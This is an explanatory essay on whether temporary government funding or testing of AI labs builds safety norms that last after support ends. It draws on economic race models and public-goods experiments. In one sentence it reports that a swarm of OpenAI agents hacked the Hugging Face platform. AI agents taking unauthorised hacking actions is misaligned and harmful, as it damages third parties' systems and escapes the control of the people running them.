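# Does government funding leave lasting safety norms at AI labs after the money ends?

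## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Governments award grants to researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), run institutes that test new models for dangerous abilities, and sometimes consider tax breaks for companies that spend more on safety. The relevant companies are AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Part of the case for this support is the hope that a lab used to doing safety work will continue it after the money or the programme ends.

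No published study appears to have followed AI labs past the end of safety funding. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that there were no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on the measures' long-term effectiveness was limited. Any answer therefore has to come from related evidence, such as economic models, laboratory experiments, and what happened at clinics, hospitals and firms after their funding stopped. This evidence is easy to misread unless the claim is stated precisely.

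### The claim

The law professor Yonathan Arbel gives the fullest statement of the claim in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), which proposes tax credits for safety research, advantages in government purchasing, and public awards. He argues that money supplies the "activation energy", while culture and competition produce the larger and more durable effect. Leading labs would compete visibly on safety, and smaller labs would copy them even though no regulation requires it. By culture he means the attitudes that govern what people do "when no one is looking", as when an engineer stays late to check the numbers once more. He thinks these attitudes matter a great deal because regulators see little of what happens inside a lab.

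Other proposals rely on a similar idea. In its memo *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a tax credit that would expire after ten years and predicts a "self-reinforcing cycle" of responsible development. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) proposes an international fund, backed by governments "at least initially", for alignment research (research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend). Neither explains what would sustain the work after public money stopped.

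Arbel's examples support only part of his case. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars. The American nuclear industry set up its own safety body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, before regulators had codified the norms it taught. Both cases show that safety practice can come before law, but neither involved a government that paid for the practice and then stopped. Arbel also concedes that the effects of status competition tend to persist after an intervention, "unlike with tax credits". On his account, then, a subsidy has lasting effects only if it sets off something else, such as status competition.

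### Why a lab may spend too little

The usual argument for public support starts from the premise that labs pay for safety while others get much of the benefit. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, which causes its victims psychological and social harm. A lab that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. The result is an imbalance in spending, which Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, put at tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. They argue that labs keep the rewards of powerful AI and pass the gravest risks on to society.

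Even when safety research succeeds, a lab that publishes a better technique has paid to develop something its competitors can use for free.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models how far profit alone can close the gap. It considers one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run customer-service chatbots. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety training, then bargains with each business over an access fee. The businesses add safety training of their own and then compete for customers. Only the businesses lose money directly from accidents, but the provider still gains from safety because a safer model is worth more to them and so earns it a higher fee. The provider gets only a share of that extra value through bargaining, so it may invest less than would maximise the industry's profit or the welfare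 of the market as a whole. The businesses generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because they are competing with one another.

Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. For everyday failures, some safety spending pays for itself, so it doesn't depend on a subsidy or a norm.

If a lab underspends on safety because others share the benefit, a subsidy corrects its incentives only while the money lasts. For the effect to persist, something else must have changed by the time the funding ends. One possibility is the lab's costs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) notes that exploratory safety research combines benefits that spill over to others with fixed, upfront expense. A lab whose set-up costs someone has already covered may find the running costs tolerable. The other possibility, which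 Arbel has in mind, is a change in what people at the lab expect of themselves and of each other.

### What labs have received

Three kinds of public support tend to run together in this debate, and they reach a lab by different routes.

Grants to outside researchers pay universities, non-profit groups and independent scientists. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models and funds safety research, gives alignment grants of this kind. A lab can read the results and hire the researchers, but the grants don't change its own budget, so any effect on its habits is indirect.

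Payments to the companies themselves would affect the lab's budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25% tax credit, open only to developers whose safety spending exceeds the previous year's. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel considers a hypothetical developer with $40 million of qualifying research and treats a quarter of that, $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At the US corporate rate of 21%, the exemption would save the company $2.1 million, whereas a credit deducted directly from its tax bill would save it the full $10 million. The credit would therefore give a research director nearly five times the financial incentive. Arbel was still arguing for this kind of credit in April 2026.

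Services are the remaining kind, as when a government tests a company's model at public expense and tells the company what it found. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release (Brookings, *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, 2025). Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in 2026 (Engadget, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*). By then the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it has since changed its name again.

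Of the three, labs have mainly received services. They have also received large public payments, but for other purposes. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Breaking Defense, 2025). The contracts were for developing AI agents for defence work, according to GovConWire's *CDAO Partners With Frontier AI Companies to Strengthen National Security Capabilities*. There is no comparable public record of a government paying these companies to research the safety of their own models. Some support runs the other way. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a British government laboratory free use of their models. So the version of the claim in which government payments to a lab lead to a safety culture has largely not been tried at the labs it concerns.

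### Norms, persistence and additionality

A safety norm is a shared expectation, inside an organisation or across an industry, that people do safety work even when nobody pays for it or compels it. Persistence is a broader term for whatever part of a programme's effect remains, for any reason, after the funding or incentive has ended. An outsider can observe persistence in budgets and staffing, and a norm is one explanation for it.

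Additionality is the activity that happened only because of the funding. In *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D Subsidies*, Falk distinguishes input additionality, the money a company spends beyond what it would have spent anyway, from behavioural additionality, a permanent change in how the company conducts itself. The claim seems to be about behavioural additionality in Falk's sense, but researchers also use the term in other ways. *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy* identifies at least four meanings, including one that covers lasting changes in behaviour and another that covers temporary ones. An evaluation can therefore report behavioural additionality without having found any change that outlasted the grant.

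Crowding out happens when an outside payment or rule replaces money people would have spent themselves, or weakens their own willingness to act. If a lab planned to spend $40 million on safety, receives $10 million, and cuts its own contribution to $30 million, the public has bought no extra safety work, but the lab can go back to contributing $40 million later. If engineers who used to test models out of professional pride come to regard testing as something the government pays for, the lab may do less testing after the payment ends than it did before the payment began. Crowding in happens when the payment or rule strengthens willingness or draws in more private money.

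The evidence on individuals gives some reason for caution. The review *Fostering Long-Term Behavior Change With Financial Incentives* reports that people tend to return to their earlier behaviour soon after payments stop, and names social norms as one of four psychological levers that might prevent this. A company, however, has budgets, job descriptions and written procedures that can keep a practice in place for a while after enthusiasm has gone.

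### What else can keep safety work going

Frey and Rogers (2014), in *Persistence*, describe four ways an effect can outlast a programme: people may form habits, they may come to think differently, the programme may have changed how much money or effort it takes to act in future, or outside forces may reinforce the behaviour. Habits and new ways of thinking can develop into a norm, but the other two can keep a lab's safety work going for years without one.

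A lab may keep testing its models after the funding ends for reasons other than a lasting safety culture. The most ordinary is profit, since companies want reliable products and a badly tested model may frighten off business customers. A lab may also keep using evaluation software that a grant paid for until it needs replacing, because it costs little to run again. If a law makes a voluntary practice mandatory, continued testing is evidence only of compliance.

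A lab that raised its safety spending in late 2026 would have had many reasons unrelated to any earlier grant. Public pressure is currently strong. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also thinks new federal legislation has become more likely, though a presidential veto would be hard to overcome. OpenAI came under scrutiny after a swarm of its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and its president was among six technology executives who later signed a voluntary White House accord on safety, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

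A lab may also do safety work to shape the rules it expects. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine companies' evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques as ways to influence the law. If they are right, some safety work would last only as long as the threat of regulation.

Finally, the funding may not have ended. In October 2026 the British government announced extra money for UK AISI, about $160 million at the exchange rate in Reid's article. Labs' continued cooperation with a programme that is still growing is no evidence that safety norms last after funding ends.

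### Measuring what remains

The persistence ratio compares a funded group with a comparison group, that is, similar people or organisations that never had the funding:

persistence ratio = (gap between the groups after funding ends) ÷ (gap between the groups during funding)

A ratio of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means none of it did. A negative ratio means the funded group ended up below the comparison group, as motivational crowding out would predict.

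In a hypothetical case, two labs each spend 5% of their research budget on safety before a government starts to fund one of them.

| | Funded lab | Comparison lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| During funding | 9% | 6% | 3 points |
| After funding ends | 8% | 7% | 1 point |

The ratio is 1 ÷ 3, so a third of the effect remains. An official who looked only at the funded lab would see spending rise from 5% to 8% and credit the programme with three lasting points, although two of them also appeared at the lab that received nothing. The official would also conclude that three quarters of the effect remained, because spending rose by four points during the funding and was still three points up afterwards. The rule in the proposed US tax credit has a similar weakness, because it compares a company's spending with the previous year's, and safety spending at a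 fast-growing company would probably rise anyway.

A gap can close because the funded group declines or because the other group catches up, and the ratio doesn't distinguish between the two. This problem is familiar from research on schooling. Bailey et al. describe how good later environments can produce rapid fade-out by giving untreated children the same chance to learn. In the invented case, the gap shrank by two points, one from decline at the funded lab and one from growth at the other. If the comparison lab grew by copying the funded lab's methods, as Arbel predicts, the ratio would be low even though the funding had succeeded. A study of his claim would need comparison labs that the funded ones could not influence, and these would be hard to find in an industry with so few leading companies, all of which hire from one another.

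Strong evidence would start with a credible comparison group, preferably one where chance or an arbitrary cut-off decided which labs were funded, because labs that volunteer for a programme may already have cared more about safety. The US testing agreements appear to offer a partial comparison, since OpenAI and Anthropic joined well before Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the companies chose when to sign.

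The researchers would also have to keep measuring long after the funding ends. A month later, the staff whom a grant paid for may still work at the lab. A lasting norm has to survive the next budget round and the departure of the people who first held it.

The test also requires that no other incentive, such as a new law, a new grant or higher customer demand, has replaced the funding. If one has, researchers can still look at safety work that it doesn't reward, such as running tests that no customer sees and no law requires, or holding back a release even when doing so hurts the lab. If that work continues at the funded labs and is rarer at the others, a norm becomes the more likely explanation.

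## When a temporary subsidy should have a lasting effect

A subsidy that has ended can still influence a lab in two ways. It may have covered a one-time cost, or it may have changed how many other labs do safety work. Simple arithmetic shows when either effect is enough to keep the safety work going. The numbers in both worked examples are illustrations, not estimates for any real lab.

### Paying the set-up cost

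Suppose a safety activity, such as testing every new model for dangerous abilities, is worth b a year to a lab because it prevents costly failures and reassures customers. The lab pays c a year to run the activity. It also has to pay F once to start it, by hiring a team and building the tests. If the lab borrows F at an interest rate of r, the loan costs rF a year, so the lab starts without help only if

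b ≥ c + rF

Once someone has paid F, the lab can't recover the money by stopping, and F drops out of the decision. The lab continues as long as

b ≥ c

A temporary subsidy therefore has a lasting effect only on labs whose benefit falls between the two thresholds. If c = $10 million a year, F = $30 million and r = 10%, interest on the set-up cost is $3 million a year. A lab then needs an annual benefit of $13 million to start without a subsidy, but only $10 million to continue.

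| Yearly benefit (b) | Starts without a subsidy? | Continues after the subsidy? | Lasting effect of the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | No | None |
| 12 | No | Yes | The activity continues |
| 14 | Yes | Yes | None, as the lab would have started anyway |

At b = 12, the activity is worth 2 a year more than it costs to run. At 10% interest, a surplus of 2 a year forever is worth 20 today, which doesn't justify spending 30. A single government payment of 10 would close the gap. At b = 8, the lab loses 2 every year it runs the activity, so the government would have to keep paying.

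The lab at b = 12 keeps testing after the funding ends, even if nobody there believes that testing is the right thing to do. A practice can persist this way without a norm, which may be why clinics in an Argentine trial kept their new routines after temporary payments stopped.

If an official funded one lab of each type, three labs would test during the programme and two afterwards. In a comparison group with the same three types, one lab would test throughout. The gap between the groups, which is the number of labs testing because of the programme, would shrink from two to one, giving a persistence ratio of one half.

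Uncertainty widens the band between the thresholds. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied firms whose product sells at an unpredictable price. A firm waits to enter the market until the price exceeds its running cost plus interest on the entry cost, and once in, it tolerates some losses before leaving. Dixit calls this "hysteresis" and found it significant even when the unrecoverable costs were small. If labs behave the same way, a subsidy might persuade a hesitant lab at b = 14 to start, and a lab at b = 9 might continue for a while in the hope that the benefit will rise.

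All of this assumes that the lab pays the set-up cost only once. Tests for dangerous abilities go out of date as models improve, and staff leave. When the lab with b = 12 has to spend another 30 to rebuild its tests, it faces its original decision again and declines to invest. If tests need rebuilding every couple of years, the subsidy's effect would last about that long.

### Bringing in enough labs

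Now suppose there is no set-up cost, but safety work is worth more to a lab when other labs do it too. Engineers may expect their employer to match the rest of the industry, and customers may come to think a lab is careless if it doesn't test. Let x be the share of labs that invest in safety. Investing is worth 6 + 8x a year to each lab and costs 10, so labs keep investing after the subsidy ends only if x is at least 0.5.

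| Labs investing, out of six | Value of safety work to each lab | Cost | What happens without a subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 10 | Nobody starts |
| 2 | 8.7 | 10 | Both stop |
| 3 | 10.0 | 10 | The group is balanced at the tipping point |
| 4 | 11.3 | 10 | The other two join |
| 6 | 14.0 | 10 | Everyone continues |

When no other lab invests, a payment of 4 a year is just enough to persuade a lab to start. If the government funds four of the six labs, safety work becomes worth 11.3 to every lab, which is more than its cost of 10, so the two unfunded labs join in. Once all six are investing, each gains 4 a year without the subsidy, and the government can stop paying. If the government funds only two labs, the other four stay out. When the money ends, the work is worth only 8.7 to the two funded labs. Once one of them stops, the value to the other drops to 7.3, so it stops too and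 the smaller programme has no lasting effect.

Economists have used this kind of reasoning to explain why people pay extra to protect the environment. In *Green consumers and public policy*, Nyborg, Howarth and Brekke (2003) argue that people's sense of responsibility may depend on what they think others are doing. Demand for green products can then settle at either a high or a low level, and a temporary tax may raise it permanently.

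Weber (2014), in *Facilitating adoption of Internet technologies and services with externalities via cost subsidization*, analyses a similar problem for online services that become more useful as more people join. Users pay no joining fee and can leave at any time, so set-up costs do not affect the result. If the number of other users makes no difference to a service's value, adoption returns after the subsidy to the level it would have reached without it. The subsidy has a lasting effect only if adoption can settle at two different levels and the subsidy pushes it past the tipping point between them.

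The size of the payment may matter less than how many labs know about it. In a game where each player does better by matching the others, a subsidy to one player makes cooperating more attractive to the rest, and their response makes it still more attractive to the first. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) shows that, because of this feedback, modest subsidies can be enough to bring about cooperation, provided all the players know about them. A grant that a lab kept secret would lose much of this effect.

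*Maximizing the Spread of Stable Influence* (Spencer and Howarth, 2013) reports that Oslo subsidised winter tyres that pollute less than studded ones until a set share of people used them, and then ended the subsidy. Use of the greener tyres fell only slightly and then seemed to hold steady. Spencer and Howarth think a norm explains this better than fear of disapproval, since other people can't easily see which tyres a car has. But drivers who own the tyres have already paid the set-up cost, and would probably use them for several winters without any norm. The Oslo case fits both explanations, and we would need data from after the tyres wore out to tell them apart.

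In Spencer and Howarth's own model, people may also follow those around them rather than society as a whole. If two of the six labs paid attention only to each other, funding just those two could have a lasting effect, because each would see the other investing. A funder would therefore need to know which rivals a lab compares itself with.

The example could fail in two ways. First, the payment itself may weaken labs' motivation. Nyborg and colleagues warn in *Green consumers and public policy* that a tax can reduce the influence of moral motivation if people think it relieves them of responsibility. Suppose labs come to see safety as the government's job, so that the work is worth 4 + 8x to them instead of 6 + 8x. The tipping point then rises from half of the labs to three quarters, and funding four of the six is no longer enough.

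The other is that safety work may not become more attractive as more labs do it. In experiments, many people contribute more when others do, but labs also compete. A lab may prefer to use its rivals' published research for free, or to win customers while its rivals are busy testing. If safety were worth 14 − 8x, labs would start investing whenever fewer than half were doing so and stop whenever more than half were. The industry would settle at three of six labs investing, whether or not a government had once funded four.

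### Models of AI developers

Researchers have modelled AI developers' safety decisions in more detail than this. Three of the models are closely relevant to subsidies and voluntary norms, but none includes a period after a subsidy ends.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, consider labs that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A lab with better performance is more likely to win the race, while a disaster wipes out the prize and costs every lab something. The government can make computing power cheaper. Whether that helps depends on three quantities: α, which measures how quickly safety improves with more computing power, β, which measures the same thing for performance, and θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. For identical labs, cheaper computing power lowers safety if

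θ > α/β

For example, suppose that α and β are both 0.5, θ is 1.5, and a lab has a 75% chance of avoiding a disaster. If the lab buys four times as much computing power and divides it in the same proportions as before, its performance doubles, but its chance of avoiding a disaster falls to about 68% because the extra resources for safety don't fully offset the greater difficulty of controlling the system.

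A subsidy to only one lab doesn't reliably help either. A small one can reduce safety by intensifying the race, and helping a lab that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often does harm. A very large subsidy works in the model because the other labs can no longer compete, so the favoured lab has room to be careful. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but didn't prove them in general.

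The labs in this model make their choices once, and the paper leaves repeated periods to future work. If the price of computing power went back up and the labs chose again, they would return to their original decisions. This is not evidence that safety spending fades after a subsidy, because the model is built so that nothing carries over from one round to the next. The most likely lasting effect of a very large subsidy would be one dominant lab, which is a change in the market and not a norm.

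In Tsoy's October 2026 model, one provider supplies a language model to competing businesses, and a subsidy makes safety training cheaper for either the provider or the businesses. As long as the businesses do some safety training of their own, they aim for a fixed total and cut back when the provider does more, so only a subsidy to the businesses raises the total. If the provider already does all the training, a subsidy to the provider does raise the total. When an AI lab sells to other companies, cutbacks by those companies can therefore offset a subsidy to the lab, and an official wouldn't find this crowding out in the lab's own accounts.

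Tsoy also compares subsidies with audits and fines. An audit that enforces a minimum standard never lowers total safety training, but one that is too strict may drive the provider out of the market. Fines for accidents increase safety training but reduce the provider's profits, while subsidies increase both at the public's expense.

The economic model runs through its four stages once, from the provider's investment to the businesses' competition for customers, with any subsidy in place throughout. If the stages are run again without the subsidy, training returns to its original level. In Tsoy's main approximation, a business's training doesn't depend on how much its competitors do, so there is no tipping point. A subsidy could still have a lasting effect through set-up costs, because the provider and the businesses mostly buy training data. Part of the gain would survive if data bought with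 the subsidy were still useful for the next generation of AI models, but not if each generation needed new data. The economic model can't be used to determine which would happen, because it covers only one generation.

The model closest to a norm is in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). Two developers race for a large prize, and in each round a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves faster. If skipping them makes a developer one and a half times as fast, and the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, developers skip precautions even though the group would do better if they all took them. Above that range developers choose safety anyway, and below it the group does better by taking the risk.

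Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to be safe. Either the other developer or an outside institution punishes a developer who breaks the promise by slowing it down, but developers who never promised go unpunished. In part of the range where interests conflict, the most successful strategy is to make the promise, keep it if the other developer makes it too, and punish cheating. When punishment alone is not very effective, adding promises makes unsafe development rarer. Some cheating persists when punishing sets back the punisher as much as the cheat.

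This model has no subsidy, and its punishments never stop. Its results are long-run averages of how much of the time each strategy prevails as developers copy successful rivals and occasionally try a new strategy at random. These averages don't depend on where the developers started, so they would be the same if a subsidy had once moved every developer to safe behaviour, even if the effect took decades to fade. The model supports voluntary promises as long as someone enforces them, but it can't show whether they would survive after enforcement ended.

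*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025), a more recent paper in the same tradition, also assumes that the incentive is permanent. It models firms choosing between technologies, with a budget for encouraging them to make and keep agreements. Rewards worked better than punishments. In one of the two simulated games, however, coordination fell almost to zero when most of the reward budget went to firms for signing agreements and little was left for firms that kept them. A government that pays labs to adopt a safety policy without checking whether they follow it could have the same problem.

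### Competition after the funding ends

Both worked examples hold the yearly cost of safety fixed, but competition can raise it. If testing delays a release by a month, a lab loses few sales when its rivals are a year behind, but many when they are about to release something similar. Those lost sales are part of c, even though they don't appear in the safety team's budget.

Suppose that c rises from 10 to 12.5 after the funding ends. The lab at b = 12, the only one that the subsidy had changed for good, now stops. Only the lab at b = 14 continues, and it never needed the money. If the cost had risen during the programme, the subsidy might have hidden the change until the last payment.

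In the second example, suppose all six labs are investing when the cost rises from 10 to 13. Safety work is still worth 14 to each of them, so at first they all keep investing, but the tipping point has moved from half of the labs to seven eighths. Before the rise, three labs could have stopped and the other three would just have covered their costs. Now, if one lab stops, the work is worth only 12.7 to the other five, so they stop too. If the cost rises above 14, investment can't last even when all six labs are investing.

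Models of AI races describe this kind of pressure. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early version of the race model that Han and colleagues used, safe developers can abandon precautions once they see careless rivals pulling ahead. Reciprocity may not prevent this. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, a strategy that sustains cooperation in many repeated games. They report that this didn't make safe behaviour more common in short races for a very large prize, where a developer who falls behind has little time to respond.

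In Tsoy's model, competition pushes businesses to invest more in preventing everyday failures, but it also reduces the profits that pay for this investment, so stronger competition can lower total investment.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows as the leading firm's technology moves further ahead of safety. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, constant racing can't be an equilibrium, and the leading firm pauses at times to let safety catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

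A temporary programme has the best chance of a lasting effect in the middle range, although Fudenberg and Koh don't model one. If public funding or testing led two firms to expect restraint from each other, they could keep holding back out of self-interest after the programme ended. They could also return to racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing becomes easier to sustain when firms care less about future profits or when safety research slows down, and the end of a grant programme could slow that research.

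Secrecy also makes restraint harder. A firm that can develop a model internally for some time before its rival finds out can build a larger lead before the rival responds, so it has more to gain from breaking an understanding. A government testing programme that showed each lab how far the others had got would reduce that temptation, but only while the testing continued.

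## Public-goods experiments in which the incentive is withdrawn

Economic models of AI developers leave out what happens after a subsidy ends, but researchers can observe this in laboratory experiments. In a public-goods game, each player gains by keeping money, while the group gains most if everyone contributes. Experimenters can add an incentive to contribute, remove it after some rounds, and see what the players do next. Players don't buy equipment or train staff, so set-up costs can't explain an effect that lasts. Any lasting effect must come from the players' habits, preferences or beliefs about one another, and a norm would also have to work through these.

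### How the game works

Nakagawa, Lefebvre and Stenger (2022), in *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference*, used a standard version of the game. Four players stay in the same group for 30 rounds. In each round every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared account. Each token in the account pays 0.4 tokens to all four members, including the player who contributed it. A player who contributes c tokens therefore earns

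20 − c + 0.4 × (total contributed by the group)

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The four members together receive 1.6 for that token. The table gives each player's earnings when everyone contributes either all 20 tokens or none.

| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each player who keeps everything earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
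| One | 8 | 28 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Four | 32 | – |

A player earns 12 tokens more by keeping the 20 than by contributing them, whatever the others do. If three players contribute, for example, the fourth earns 44 by keeping the tokens and 32 by contributing. But if all four keep their tokens, each ends up with 20 instead of 32. A lab that publishes safety research for its rivals to use is in a similar position. Players who cared only about money would contribute nothing, and a past incentive would not change that once it had ended.

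Players usually start by contributing 40 to 60% of their tokens and then give less as the rounds go on. Economists attribute much of this decline to conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. When they see free-riders in their group, they cut their own contributions, which leads other conditional cooperators to cut theirs.

To classify the players, Nakagawa and colleagues asked each of them before the main game how much they would give at each of 21 possible average contributions by the other three. Of the 120 players, 37.5% were strong conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose closely in line with the others'. Another 30% were weak conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose less reliably. About 22% were free-riders, who offered less than a tenth of their tokens on average, and the rest fit none of these types.

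Because so many people are conditional cooperators, a temporary incentive might have a lasting effect. If it persuades free-riders to contribute for a while, conditional cooperators see others contributing and may keep contributing themselves after the incentive ends. The tipping-point example, in which enough funded labs led the others to join, relied on the same reasoning.

### Punishment, approval and a message

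Nakagawa and colleagues ran their experiment with students in Strasbourg in 2017. They assigned 40 players, in ten groups, to each of three conditions. Everyone played five rounds without an incentive, ten rounds with one, and fifteen more without it. At the start of the sixth round, the players learned that the incentive would later stop.

In the punishment condition, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay 0.25 tokens to take one token from any of them, up to ten tokens per person. In the approval condition, they could give each other up to ten points, which cost nothing and had no cash value. In the message condition, before every decision, they had to click a button to acknowledge a red notice in a blinking frame, which said that the best contribution for them and their group was 20 tokens each.

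| Average contribution per player, out of 20 | Before (rounds 1–5) | During (rounds 6–15) | After (rounds 16–30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 5.4 | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| Approval | 5.4 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| Message | 5.0 | 8.8 | 5.1 |

All three incentives raised contributions, punishment the most, and contributions fell significantly in every condition once the incentive ended. Nakagawa and colleagues found no significant difference at the 5% level between average contributions before the incentive began and after it ended, though approval came close. They acknowledge that with only ten groups in each condition, a test could easily miss a modest effect.

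Their regressions gave a more favourable result. After adjusting for the way contributions fall over time, they found that players in all three conditions gave significantly more after the incentive than before it. The adjustment is large, however. In the message condition, the estimated decline is about 0.7 tokens a round, or 14 tokens between the middle of the first phase and the middle of the last, but players were giving only 5 tokens to begin with. The regression allows for this by estimating an underlying willingness to contribute that can fall below zero, but its conclusion still depends on a guess about what would have happened without the message.

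The experiment had no control group that never received an incentive, which would have settled whether the incentive had a lasting effect. The opening rounds are a poor substitute. Contributions fell to 15% of the tokens by the fifth round, and Nakagawa and colleagues suspect that players gave so little because they knew this part of the game would last only five rounds. An unusually low starting point makes the later contributions look higher by comparison.

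The averages also conceal differences between types of player. Each cell below gives the average contribution before, during and after the incentive.

| Type of player | Punishment | Approval | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong conditional cooperators | 6.6 → 14.1 → 7.9 | 8.4 → 13.3 → 9.7 | 6.9 → 11.2 → 6.0 |
| Weak conditional cooperators | 6.2 → 16.2 → 9.3 | 4.2 → 9.8 → 5.0 | 3.4 → 6.0 → 2.7 |
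| Free-riders | 3.3 → 14.6 → 6.1 | 3.1 → 8.2 → 6.2 | 1.7 → 5.9 → 5.0 |
| No clear type | 4.2 → 14.6 → 6.8 | 3.7 → 10.7 → 3.1 | 8.0 → 12.8 → 9.0 |

Under the threat of punishment, all types gave similar amounts. Nakagawa and colleagues emphasize the free-riders who saw the message, whose contributions tripled and then hardly fell when the message disappeared. They conclude that the message had the most persistent effect of the three. But there were only seven free-riders in that condition, and both kinds of conditional cooperator ended up giving less than they had at the start. Nakagawa and colleagues also report that approval "backfires" on weak conditional cooperators. These players' average contribution rose slightly, from 4.2 to 5.0, so "backfires" here means that their contributions rose less than those of strong conditional cooperators.

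After punishment ended, contributions became polarised, with many players giving either everything or nothing. Groups contributed an average of about 31 of their 80 tokens, with a standard deviation of 32, so few groups were close to the average. Some groups seem to have kept cooperating without the threat of punishment, while cooperation collapsed in others, as one would expect if each group had a tipping point.

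### Experiments with a control group

Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, used the same payoffs in the same city two years earlier. Of their 200 players, 40 were a control group that played 30 rounds with no incentive. The others had an incentive for the first fifteen rounds and none for the last fifteen, and they knew this from the start. Depending on the condition, they could fine each other, express disapproval, give each other money or express approval. Fines and gifts of money cost the sender a quarter of a token for each token taken or given, while disapproval and approval were free.

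The last column of the table gives the persistence ratio, the share of each incentive's effect that remained after it ended.

| Condition | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 | Last five rounds | Persistence ratio, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Fines | 15.1 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 0.76 |
| Disapproval | 12.9 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.38 |
| Gifts of money | 12.8 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 0.82 |
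| Approval | 15.1 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 0.67 |

In all four conditions, players gave significantly more than the control group over the last fifteen rounds. Lefebvre and Stenger are inconsistent about which incentive lasted best. They write in their summary that rewards have "much stronger persistent effects than sanctions", but they rank fines first in one of their numbered results. Gifts of money have the highest ratio over all fifteen rounds, but about half of their effect remained by the last five, compared with roughly 70% for fines. Disapproval came last on both measures.

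These ratios probably overstate what the incentives achieved. In the first five rounds after an incentive ended, players in three of the four conditions contributed between 9.8 and 11.2 tokens on average. The control group had contributed 9.9 in the first five rounds of the game, and its contributions then declined much as theirs did. The end of an incentive may have felt like the start of a new game, in which people try cooperating again, and the control players had no such interruption. Lefebvre and Stenger accept they can't rule out that the incentives had no true lasting effect.

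They also looked for a reason why rewards might last, and suggest delayed reciprocity, because players who had received many rewards contributed more later on. Players who had received many punishments contributed less. Part of this difference reflects the players' characters, since generous players attracted the rewards and free-riders the punishments. In further sessions with gifts of money, changing the rewarded phase to ten or twenty rounds made little difference. When players didn't know how many rounds would follow the rewards, contributions were no longer significantly above the control group's, but only 20 people played this version.

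Bruttel and Friehe (2014), in *Can short-term incentives induce long-lasting cooperation?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their players could punish each other throughout a 20-round game. For the first ten rounds, some groups earned an unusually high return on contributions and others could punish cheaply. Both then switched to the less favourable terms that the control group had faced from the start. Cooperation deteriorated quickly, "eventually trending below" that of the control group.

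The evidence for a fall below the control group is weaker than this sounds. *Path dependence in public-good games* (Bruttel and Friehe, 2011), a working paper that appears to describe the same experiment, gives round-by-round results for 164 students in Konstanz. In the high-return groups, each contributed token paid every member 0.5 tokens before the switch and 0.3 after it. These groups contributed more than the control group in the first two rounds after the switch, though the second difference was only marginally significant. From the third round onwards, they contributed neither significantly more nor significantly less than the control group. Cheap punishment hadn't significantly raised contributions in the first place, so there was little effect that could persist.

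The direction of change in contributions is better established. Between the first and second halves of the last ten rounds, contributions fell in the vast majority of groups that once had better terms, but stayed level or rose in most control groups. The formerly favoured groups might well have ended up clearly below the control groups if the game had continued, but the experiment stopped too soon to tell.

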